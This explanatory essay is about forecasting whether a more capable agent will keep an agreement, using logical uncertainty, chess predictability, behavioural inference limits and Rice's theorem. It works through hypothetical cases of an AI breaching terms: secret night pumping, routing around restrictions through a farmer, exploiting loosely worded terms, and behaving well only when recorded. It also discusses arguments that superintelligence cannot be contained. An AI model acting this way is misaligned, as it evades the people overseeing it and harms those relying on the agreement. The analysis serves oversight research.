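# Using logical uncertainty to forecast whether a smarter agent will keep an agreement

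## Why knowing a program's code does not tell you what it will do

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already has. For example, someone can read a short program that prints digits of pi, understand every line, and agree that it has exactly one answer for each place. They will still not know what it prints for place 10¹⁰⁰ (a one followed by a hundred zeros), because no computer can carry the calculation that far. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observed that most people would assign a probability of about one tenth to each possible digit, even though "nothing random is happening" and mathematicians had not proved at the time that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

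A person considering an agreement with a smarter agent can be in the same position. Suppose the agent hands over its complete source code. Whether it will keep the agreement follows from that code, just as the digit follows from the pi program, but the person cannot work it out in the time they have. They need a probability and some reason to trust it, and ordinary probability theory is the wrong tool for producing one.

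### Doubts about the world and doubts about consequences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker knows which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of the output. If the input depends on a coin toss the onlooker did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, meaning it is about how the world is. Thinking will not remove it, so someone has to look at the coin. If the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the onlooker has not done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical. The onlooker can reduce it by thinking, without any new observation. Similarly, a poker player who cannot see the other hand is empirically uncertain, while a spectator who sees every card but has not yet worked out who wins is logically uncertain. Most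 real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty.

We treat the smarter agent, S, as a program. Let Keep(n) stand for the sentence "in situation n, if the agreement is in force, S acts within its terms". Two assumptions make Keep(n) a claim about a calculation.

One assumption is that the code shown is the code that runs. If somebody might have swapped it, the forecaster has empirical doubt as well as logical doubt. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the code is genuine, and who would put 95% on Keep(7) if it is, gets only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% from reading the code. Any further probability from the other 10% of cases has to come from different evidence.

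The other assumption is that the situation can be written down as an input that includes everything S would perceive, whatever S has in memory, and any random numbers S uses. "A crisis" covers a huge number of inputs, and a forecaster would be empirically uncertain which of them will come up. If S also always answers in finite time, and the terms are exact enough to check an answer against, a person with enough computing power could settle Keep(7) by running S on input 7 and checking its answer. So any doubt a reader of the code still has about Keep(7) is purely logical.

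### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for this doubt

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true.

1. An "if A then B" statement is false only when A is true and B is false. Since φ is true, the statement "if 1+1=2, then φ" is true as well.
2. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.
3. So Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ). The left side is 1, and therefore Pr(φ) = 1.

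If the digit is not 7, the same steps applied to "the digit is not a 7" give Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the forecaster cannot give the sensible answer of one tenth. The same problem arises when φ is replaced by Keep(7), because the forecaster must give it probability 1 or 0 before anyone has run S.

The argument does not depend on the odd use of "if" that lets 1+1=2 imply facts about the digits of pi. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a line-by-line record of a program's run is a proof of the program's output. So every true claim about what a terminating program outputs is a theorem, and the laws of probability assign certainty to theorems. Those laws presuppose logical omniscience, which means already seeing every consequence of one's beliefs. A bounded reasoner has limited computing time and does not see them all.

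The loss matters in practice because people update on logical evidence all the time and often do it well. The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this check. Say there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway. The chance of a pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, even though nobody observed anything new about the world. On the strict reading, this update is impossible because the formula had probability 1 or 0 all along.

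Mathematicians hold graded beliefs of this sort about conjectures well before anyone proves or refutes them. Garrabrant and colleagues mention being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, after Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. Standard probability theory does not determine how much their confidence should have risen.

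### Coherence, calibration and Dutch books

If probabilities for logical claims cannot obey all the usual laws, we need another standard for judging them. Researchers rely on three, and a bounded reasoner can meet some of them much more fully than others.

Coherence means that probabilities assigned to logical sentences obey the laws of probability. *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) first formalized the idea. Let T be a formal theory that can express claims about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A probability assignment P is coherent if every theorem of T gets probability 1 and if, whenever T proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). A forecaster who assigns 0.7 to Keep(7) and 0.5 to its negation is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. Changing the 0.5 to 0.3 fixes the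 sum.

A forecaster who is unsure about Keep(7) is not coherent, because either Keep(7) or its negation is a theorem, and theorems must get probability 1. Gaifman showed that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of calling sentences true or false. A theorem is true in every one of them, so a coherent reasoner can doubt only sentences that T can neither prove nor refute. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a coherent assignment of probabilities as the state of knowledge someone might reach after thinking forever, and no program can compute one.

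Calibration is a weaker requirement. Among claims given probability p, a share of about p should turn out true. If a forecaster puts 30% on each of a hundred claims and eighty turn out true, the forecaster's probabilities are of little use. A bounded reasoner can be well calibrated about facts it can't compute. If it puts 10% on "this digit is a 7" at a thousand far-off places of pi, it should be right about a hundred times. But a forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much about individual cases. Suppose S would keep the agreement in 90 of 100 listed situations. A forecaster who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, even with no idea which ten situations would lead to a breach.

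A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at a person's stated odds, that together lose money whatever happens. We can read a probability of 0.7 as a willingness to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. The forecaster who assigns 0.7 to Keep(7) and 0.5 to its negation will pay 120 cents for the two tickets. Exactly one of them pays out a dollar, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents. Ramsey and de Finetti used arguments like this to defend the laws of probability.

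The argument sets too high a standard for logical claims, because only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet it. A bookie who has calculated that the digit is a 4 can sell tickets on 7 at ten cents each to the person who puts 10% on 7. The bookie can never have to pay out, because there is no consistent way for the digit to be a 7. A bookie who had peeked at a coin would also make money, but the coin could have landed the other way, so those bets would not lose in every possible case. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells made this objection in 1990, noting that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not. The natural repair is to consider only bookies whose computing time is also limited. Logical induction, a 2016 theory covered in a later section, builds on that repair.

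### Attempts at a repair before 2016

Good (1950) observed in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that it is natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to give a probability of about one tenth to the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He conceded that his own theory forced him to reject this judgment. To allow it, he changed the axiom that equivalent propositions have the same probability by adding the condition "If you have seen that" they are equivalent. Under the new axiom, you become certain of a mathematical claim only once you have seen it proved. Good called beliefs that turn out to conflict "now unreasonable", which leaves open that they were reasonable earlier. He noted that chess players and applied mathematicians often assume a theorem is true because it is very likely and checking it would take too long.

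Good's axiom drops the requirement that a forecaster know every logical consequence of what they know, but it adds few other constraints. A forecaster who has proved nothing about Keep(7) may give it a probability of 0.02 or 0.98. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to all proposals that relax the requirement until a proof is found, including one that Hacking made in 1967. They still consider Hacking's approach similar in spirit to theirs, since he also looked for weaker versions of coherence and of the Dutch book test. In the same year, Savage asked for a probability theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. *Logical Induction* also credits Savage with the idea that, when nothing else bears on a claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true. The probability of one tenth for a digit of pi follows from this principle.

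In 2012, Demski proposed an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities and approaches a coherent assignment in the limit. This guarantee is weak, because an algorithm can meet it while giving 100% to both "S accepts the offer" and "S refuses the offer" until it finishes running S. Anyone deciding whether to sign needs a good probability before then.

Soares and Fallenstein surveyed logical uncertainty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. It adds that most practical reasoning involves some of this uncertainty, and that no satisfactory theory of it existed at the time.

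Two partial successes followed. The *Inductive Coherence* paper by Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to make probabilities respect logical relations before those relations are proved. If a fast procedure can list pairs of equivalent sentences, the gap between the two probabilities in each pair shrinks towards zero as the list goes on, even when the shortest proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially. Companion work showed how to get the probability of one tenth for digits of pi. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could get either property alone but had found it difficult to get both at once. They achieved both later in 2016, with logical induction.

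### Properties that no method can combine

Some combinations of requirements are impossible to satisfy. The claim that S keeps the agreement in every situation has the form "for every n, such-and-such", where a finite calculation can check each case. Logicians call claims of this form Π₁. It seems reasonable to require that, if the claim is true, someone who sees S comply in situation 1, situation 2, and so on without end should give it a probability that rises towards 1. This requirement is called Gaifman inductivity.

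Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that a reasoner who meets this requirement, along with some plausible coherence properties, must end up assigning arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014). These statements have the form "for every x there is a y", or Π₂. One claim of this form is "for every dispute that arises, there is a later step at which S settles it". The result applies to probabilities that a program can at least approximate, which are the only ones a real forecaster could use.

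Garrabrant and colleagues restate the conflict as four properties that a set of probabilities cannot all have: a program can approximate the probabilities, they are coherent in a weak sense, they do not settle at 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof, and they satisfy Gaifman inductivity. The researchers gave up Gaifman inductivity.

For someone weighing an agreement, that looks like the right one to give up. Without it, no acceptable general method can guarantee that a forecaster who sees S keep the terms enough times will become nearly certain that S always keeps them. The forecaster may still become very confident of this, and may even prove it. The problem does not arise for the single sentence Keep(n), because one finite run of S shows whether it is true. A decision about situation n depends only on that sentence.

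## Choosing what to forecast: the action, the outcome or compliance

Suppose S runs the pumps on a reservoir that it shares with a town, and the agreement requires S to leave at least 40% of the water in place. A forecaster could try to predict exactly which pumps S will run and when. They could instead predict an outcome, such as whether the farms that S irrigates will have a good harvest. Or they could predict only whether S will keep the agreement, which is the statement Keep(n). These predictions can have very different probabilities, and a forecaster who is good at one may be poor at the others.

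### Why a weaker player cannot predict every move

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a former online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes the letter in its article *Vingean uncertainty*. According to another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play.

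The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves in advance.

Yampolskiy (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. A person who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. The proof omits an important condition, which is that the person's computation is limited. A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, line by line. The reader is right, though this would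 take impossibly long, and Arbital's statement covers only prediction "without machine aid". Vinge's principle therefore applies to bounded reasoners, like the person in the previous section who has S's code but no time to run it.

The principle also leaves room to predict many of the moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to choose chess moves with almost no searching ahead, and measured how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, a top chess program. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) gives their best result as 63.5%, from a network that reached a grandmaster-level rating against humans online. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski note that this network was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 in a tournament of chess engines. They argue that imitating a player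 who searches ahead is a poor way to learn to play without searching, partly because the imitator, when it plays on its own, reaches different positions from those in the games it learned from.

In weaker networks, too, matching moves is only loosely linked to playing well. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a network that matched 22% of Stockfish's moves had a rating of 1075, and one that matched 37% had a rating of 1467. But one that matched 29% was rated 1078, lower than one that matched 27%, which was rated 1186. So a forecaster can predict a good share of S's acts without being nearly as capable as S, and may still get the acts that matter wrong.

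Vinge's principle fails in simple, closed games where people already know the best play. A careful adult plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Chess becomes this simple near the end of a game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes the Nalimov database, which gives correct play for every endgame with at most six pieces. Someone who consults it can tell whether a perfect player will win, but may not know which of several equally good moves the player will choose. Few real agreements are as closed as a board game, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that even tic-tac-toe stops being simple if the machine can also distract or bribe its human opponent.

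### Confidence in the result without confidence in the moves

Suppose Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game, and a forecaster can guess each one with probability one half, given the game so far. The chance of guessing all of them is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion. Even a forecaster who was right 90% of the time would have only about a 1.5% chance of guessing every move. Yet if the opponent is an ordinary club player, the same forecaster can be 99% sure that Deep Blue will win, because an enormous number of different games end in a win and the forecaster does not need to know which one will happen.

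As an agent becomes smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome they lead to. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. How sure the observer should be of the outcome depends on the agent's opponent. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three against Kasparov in 1997, so 99% confidence that it would win a given game would have been far too high.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what a poor chess player can mean by saying that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The poor player would guess the same next move for either of them. The belief changes only the forecast of the result, giving most of the probability to "Kasparov wins". Yudkowsky also describes being driven to the airport by a friend, through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently expects to arrive. For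 this he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

A commenter on the essay found this unsurprising. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because it switches the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. But the forecast depends on knowing the goal. If someone has set the thermostat to 15°C, a forecast of 20°C will be wrong however well the thermostat works.

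### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster cannot work out who will win a chess game by combining their forecasts of the individual moves. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment in which the forecaster writes down, at every turn, a probability for each move that Deep Blue could make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random using exactly those probabilities. In any given position the forecaster assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but should expect Deep Blue to do much better.

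In the extreme case, the forecaster knows nothing about chess and gives 5% to each of 20 legal moves. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen. But a RandomBlue that uses them chooses its moves at random, and any decent player will beat it.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Deep Blue must choose between a quiet move and a queen sacrifice. The forecaster thinks the quiet move gives Deep Blue a 70% chance of winning. It also thinks there is a 10% probability that the sacrifice starts a winning combination too long for the forecaster to see, which would give Deep Blue a 95% chance. Otherwise, the sacrifice leaves a 40% chance. Deep Blue can calculate whether the combination works, and sacrifices the queen only if it does. The forecaster therefore puts 90% on the quiet move and 10% on the sacrifice.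 RandomBlue picks its move at random with these same probabilities, so its choice doesn't depend on whether the combination works. To isolate the effect of this one choice, suppose that both players play equally well afterwards.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the quiet move | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of the sacrifice | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, before the move | 72.5% | 67.55% |
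| Chance of winning, after the quiet move | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of winning, after the sacrifice | 95% | 45.5% |

When Deep Blue gives up its queen, the forecaster learns that the combination works, which is bad news for Deep Blue's opponent. When RandomBlue makes the same move, the forecaster learns nothing about the combination, which still has only a 10% probability of working. RandomBlue's chance of winning is now 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%, so the surprise is good news for its opponent.

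The move probabilities leave out the connection between Deep Blue's move and the facts the forecaster could not work out. A logically omniscient forecaster would know whether the combination worked and would give probability 1 to Deep Blue's next move, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* suggested that a pinball is just as predictable as Kasparov, because it bounces about unpredictably but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A reply pointed out that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball will end up. To forecast the result of Kasparov's game from the probabilities of his individual moves, the forecaster also has to know that he is trying to win.

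### Surprises that are only mistakes

A surprising move is a sign of strength only if the player chose it for its results. Deep Blue was losing near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov when, at the last second, it dropped the move it had been calculating and played a very bad one. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made it play a random move.

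Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, Kasparov concluded that the apparent blunder showed how deeply the machine was thinking. In the next game he resigned a position he could have drawn. Campbell suspects that the bug had led Kasparov to overestimate the computer. Kasparov's spokesman, Mig Greengard, told Foo that the random move had no effect on Kasparov's play. But Greengard agreed that he missed the draw because he assumed the computer would never have allowed one.

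A forecaster can calculate the probability that a strange move came from a bug rather than from good play, without choosing one explanation in advance. Suppose a bug makes Deep Blue pick at random among 30 legal moves on one turn in 1,000. If a working Deep Blue would play the observed move in only one of 10,000 such positions, the probability that a bug caused it is (0.001 / 30) / (0.001 / 30 + 0.999 / 10,000), or about 25%. If a working Deep Blue would play it in one of 100 such positions, the probability of a bug is only about 0.3%. The same calculation applies to a strange act by S, which could be part of a plan or a malfunction.

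Kasparov was treating Deep Blue as instrumentally efficient, a term from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if its strategy always serves its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy that person can think of. An ordinary player should assume this of a modern chess program, because when its move looks like a mistake, the player has almost certainly missed something. Kasparov was strong enough that he should not have assumed it of Deep Blue.

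According to Arbital, no instrumentally efficient agents were known outside very limited domains. A commenter objected that people who discuss advanced AI usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. If S is like that, a forecaster may be able to predict some of its mistakes, including accidental breaches that don't benefit it.

### What S's competence says about Keep(n)

If a forecaster can think of a plan that serves an efficient agent's goals better than plan X, the agent will probably not choose X, unless the other plan has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden advantage. The agent may not choose the forecaster's plan either, since it may have found a better one. For example, if the forecaster sees that S could serve its goals better by secretly pumping extra water at night than by keeping the agreement, they should expect S to break the agreement, but not necessarily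 by pumping at night.

A forecaster can therefore be confident that S will reach its goals without being confident in Keep(n). Let g be the probability that S's goals, all things considered, favour keeping the terms in situation n. Suppose a highly competent S does what its goals favour 99% of the time, and a less competent agent does so 80% of the time.

- If g is 0.9, the probability of Keep(n) is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89%, for the competent agent. For the clumsy one it is 74%.
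- If g is 0.3, the competent agent keeps the terms with a probability of about 30%, and the clumsy one with a probability of 38%.

Greater competence brings the probability of Keep(n) closer to g. This makes S a safer partner if its goals probably favour compliance, and a more dangerous one if they probably do not. A forecaster cannot simply infer g from S's past conduct, because an agent's behaviour in one domain may not determine its behaviour in another, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows.

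If S's goals favour breaking the agreement, blocking every route the forecaster can think of may only lead S to use one the forecaster missed. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a similar warning from Shavit and colleagues that hard-coded restrictions may stop working on more sophisticated agents, which may reach their goals by getting the forbidden actions done some other way. For example, S might persuade a farmer to operate the pumps at night instead of doing so itself.

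The forecaster's inability to describe how S would cheat isn't reassuring either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that Vingean uncertainty makes it hard to give concrete scenarios of what a misaligned AI would do. But some things are impossible however clever the agent is. Yampolskiy quotes the example of making gold from lead with ordinary chemicals, which the known rules of chemistry forbid. If no pipe reaches the last 40% of the water and S cannot get anyone to build one, S's goals matter much less.

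S may also keep the terms because of how it makes decisions, even if its goals favour breach. Deep Blue would have won more games if it had moved its rooks diagonally, but its program considered only legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015) similarly observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock the board over. If S discards every plan that violates the terms before it compares the rest, Keep(n) can be very likely even when g is low.

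A forecaster can look for such a filter in the code without knowing which plan S will choose. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes Deep Blue's programmers reasoning this way. They did not know its future moves, but they could tell from how it searched that its moves were aimed at winning. With S, the forecaster would also have to check that every plan passes through the filter and that the filter encodes the terms as the other party understands them.

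### Comparing the three forecasts

| Forecast | Reservoir example | What the forecaster most needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact act | S runs pump 3 from 4:10 to 6:45 | Nearly everything S would calculate |
| Final outcome | The farms have a good harvest | S's goals, its competence and the conditions it faces |
| Compliance | At least 40% of the water stays | Whether S's goals, or the way it decides, keep it within the terms |

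The exact act is usually the hardest of the three to forecast, and forecasting it gives the other party more information than they need. It becomes easy when the agreement requires one simple act, such as opening a certain valve at noon. Vinge's principle doesn't rule out predicting that S will open the valve if S has a good enough reason to.

Researchers already ask AI agents for forecasts about whole runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines P(IS) as the probability that an agent will succeed at a task, given what the forecaster can see, such as a task description or partly finished work. The forecaster can estimate this without predicting each step. A forecast of Keep(n) could take the same form, with "stays within the terms" in place of "succeeds". The paper found that forecasters were overconfident, even though each ran on the same underlying model as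 the agent it judged, so none was judging a smarter agent.

Compliance is like an outcome in that many different acts can satisfy it. There is some reason to hope that such broad questions are easier to forecast than specific acts. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step.

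Counting the permitted plans is a bad way to estimate compliance. Suppose S has 1,000 possible plans, of which 990 comply with the agreement. A forecaster who considers every plan equally likely will assign Keep(n) a probability of 99%. But if S chooses the plan that best serves its goals, and that plan is one of the other ten, S will break the agreement.

The wording of the terms also affects whether the RandomBlue problem arises. Suppose an imitator picks its acts at random from the forecaster's probabilities for S. If anyone can tell from an act whether it is permitted, the imitator will comply in situation n with the same probability that the forecaster gives to S complying. The two probabilities can differ if the terms forbid whatever would harm the town, because S may know which acts are harmful when the forecaster does not, and may choose or avoid an act for that reason. Compliance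 is then itself an outcome, and forecasts of S's acts do not settle how likely it is.

### Terms that S can keep while defeating their purpose

Even a correct forecast of Keep(n) may be of little use if the terms are badly worded. The town wants drinking water, but the agreement only requires S to leave the reservoir at least 40% full. Suppose the town's intake pipe is above the waterline when the reservoir is half full. S could then pump the reservoir down to 41% without breaking the agreement and leave the town without drinking water.

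A smarter agent is more likely to notice an opening like this. According to Arbital, an AI that is efficient relative to human civilization would find any alternative to "some hoped-for logic of cooperation" that humans can see. The town might test the wording by drawing a hundred permitted pumping plans at random and find that ninety-nine leave it enough water. This would be weak evidence about the plan S would pick, because S does not choose its plans at random. If the town is 95% sure of Keep(n), but thinks there is a 60% chance that the way S would choose to comply leaves it with water, the probability that S complies and the town has water is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%.

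The agreement could instead say that S must leave the town enough water to drink. This is closer to what the town wants, but it makes Keep(n) harder to forecast. Running S on input n would show which pumps it uses, but not how much rain falls or how much people drink, so one finite run of S would no longer be enough to determine whether it had complied. The two sides could also disagree about what "enough" means. It may be better to keep the term measurable but base it on something more relevant, such as the water level at the intake pipe. S could then no longer leave the pipe dry without breaking the agreement, though it could still let the water become too dirty to drink.

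## What a record of behaviour and a copy of the code can each show

A forecaster can estimate the probability of Keep(n) from S's past behaviour or from its code. A record of past behaviour is easy to understand but may have little relevance to situation n. Someone reading the code may be unable to work out what S will do in situation n, even though the code determines it.

### What past conduct can rule out

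In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind worked out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour alone. They assume the agent acts on a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules for how its surroundings work, and chooses whatever gives the best average result according to that model. The model need not be a separate part of the agent, as long as the agent behaves as if it had one. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in one environment, but not the model. They also assume the agent is "grounded" in that environment, meaning it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to there. This is reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error.

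After the environment changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better in every world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and tries to make as many patients well as possible. In training, 40% of patients have a blood pressure marker of 1, and the rest have a marker of 0. Among patients with a marker of 1, treatment B makes everyone well and treatment A makes half of them well. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which sets everyone's marker to 1.

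The training observations don't show whether treatment B is the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. The other 60% of patients may differ in unmeasured ways, such as their fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond once a drug has changed their marker. The paper gives two world models, here called M and N, that match the training observations exactly but lead to opposite choices.

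| Share of patients who get well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| Marker fixed at 1, according to model M | 20% | 80% |
| Marker fixed at 1, according to model N | 80% | 40% |
| Marker fixed at 1, full range that fits the observations | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

Under treatment B, 40% of all patients had a marker of 1 and got well. The 60% whose response is unknown might all stay ill or all get well, so the range in the last row is 40% to 100%. Under treatment A, the observer has seen only 20% get well with a marker of 1, and another 20% stay ill.

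The observer can rule out treatment A only if the lowest possible figure for B exceeds the highest possible figure for A, but the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. They can rule out treatment B only if the lowest figure for A exceeds the highest for B, and that difference is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither difference is positive, so the AI might choose either treatment.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case, in which the agent may also see some context, such as the patient's age, before it decides. Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z. For each decision d, let p(d) be the share of training cases that had both this context and Z = z, and let m(d) be the average result in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q(d) be the share of training cases in which Z had some other value. The observer can rule out decision b if and only if there is another decision a for which

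m(a)p(a) / (p(a) + q(a)) − (m(b)p(b) + q(b)) / (p(b) + q(b)) > 0.

The first fraction is the average result of a if every unseen case goes as badly as possible. The second is the average result of b if every unseen case goes as well as possible. In the medical example there is no extra context, so both denominators are 1 and the formula gives −0.4 and −0.8 again.

A record is therefore most informative about circumstances that were already common. If we keep the two success rates among patients with a marker of 1 but let p be the share of such patients, the observer can rule out treatment A when p > 0.5p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3.

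An observer who can't rule out either treatment may still be able to assign sensible probabilities to which one the AI prefers. In both world models, patients come in five equally common types, three of which never have a marker of 1 in training. If the observer treats each of the six unknown responses as a fair coin toss, the AI prefers treatment B with probability 66%, prefers treatment A with probability 11%, and is otherwise indifferent. But these probabilities depend on the coin-toss assumption as well as on the record, and another observer could reasonably make a different assumption about the unknown responses.

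### What happens when the assumptions are weaker

Real agents may have slightly wrong beliefs or pursue a goal other than the result the observer is measuring. The paper recalculates the example for several such cases. A number closer to −1 means the observer knows less.

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct beliefs, marker fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
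| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 in total probability | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the patient is well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% of whom have a marker of 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The figures for slightly wrong beliefs come from random sampling and are a little optimistic. Moving a tenth of the probability in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9. The paper also considers an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only if the difference exceeds some margin. The observer can then rule out a decision only by showing that another is better by more than that margin.

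The ranges become narrower if the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows some of the causal relationships. If training had included trials in which doctors set the marker to 1, and the AI had learned the results, the observer could look up which treatment worked better.

### What S's record says before anyone signs

Suppose S wants good harvests and has left at least 40% of the water in the reservoir every week for five years, all of them wet. S might believe that crops recover after a missed watering, or that they die. In wet years it can water the crops and still leave 40%, so either belief produces the same record. In a drought, S has a strong reason to drain the reservoir if it believes the crops will die, but not if it believes they will recover.

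Situation n also differs from every earlier one because the agreement is in force. S may expect the agreement to change what other people do, for instance by making the town inspect the pumps more or less often. If the town has no idea what S expects, its position is close to the last row of the table, where the record gives no information.

A less obvious weakness of a spotless record is that it lacks the results of decisions S never made. The theorem needs data on the results of every decision, so it assumes that the agent tried each one at least occasionally. If S has never taken the water below 40%, nobody has seen what S would gain by doing so. S may also have behaved well because it knew that someone was keeping a record.

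Weak predictability would not be enough for the town in any case, because the town needs to rule out every way S could break the agreement. Ruling out one pumping plan is of little use if S has fifty other ways to break it.

The town could learn more by testing S under altered conditions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes such a test on an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which one is effective. An experimenter sets the factor to 1 with probability α, tells the agent, and gradually changes α. The value of α at which the agent switches treatments shows how effective it believes each one is. Richens and Everitt proved that enough tests of this kind recover nearly all of a competent agent's beliefs about the causes that matter to its goal.

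But the experimenter has to know the goal. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a world model, and that no amount of observation can distinguish them without further assumptions. The town is probably unsure of S's goals too. A long record can still support well-calibrated forecasts if new situations resemble the old ones, but the town is most likely to need the agreement in a drought unlike the situations in the record.

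### What the code adds, and Rice's theorem

Code can remove the doubt that a record leaves. Models M and N produce identical records but contain different rules for patients whose marker has changed. Anyone who could read those rules would know which treatment the AI will choose. S's code likewise settles Keep(7) for a reader who can do the calculation.

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) opens with his remark and argues for a stronger limit that no amount of calculation could overcome.

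Their argument rests on the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some procedure H could. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then stops if H predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H can exist.

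Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether the code is longer than a page.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. Given any program T and any input, one can write a new program that runs T on that input and then harms people if T ever stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether T stops, which is impossible. The same argument works if the new program drains the reservoir instead of harming people, so nobody can write a compliance checker that works for every program. The researchers then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and conclude that no procedure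 can guarantee its containment.

### One program with a deadline

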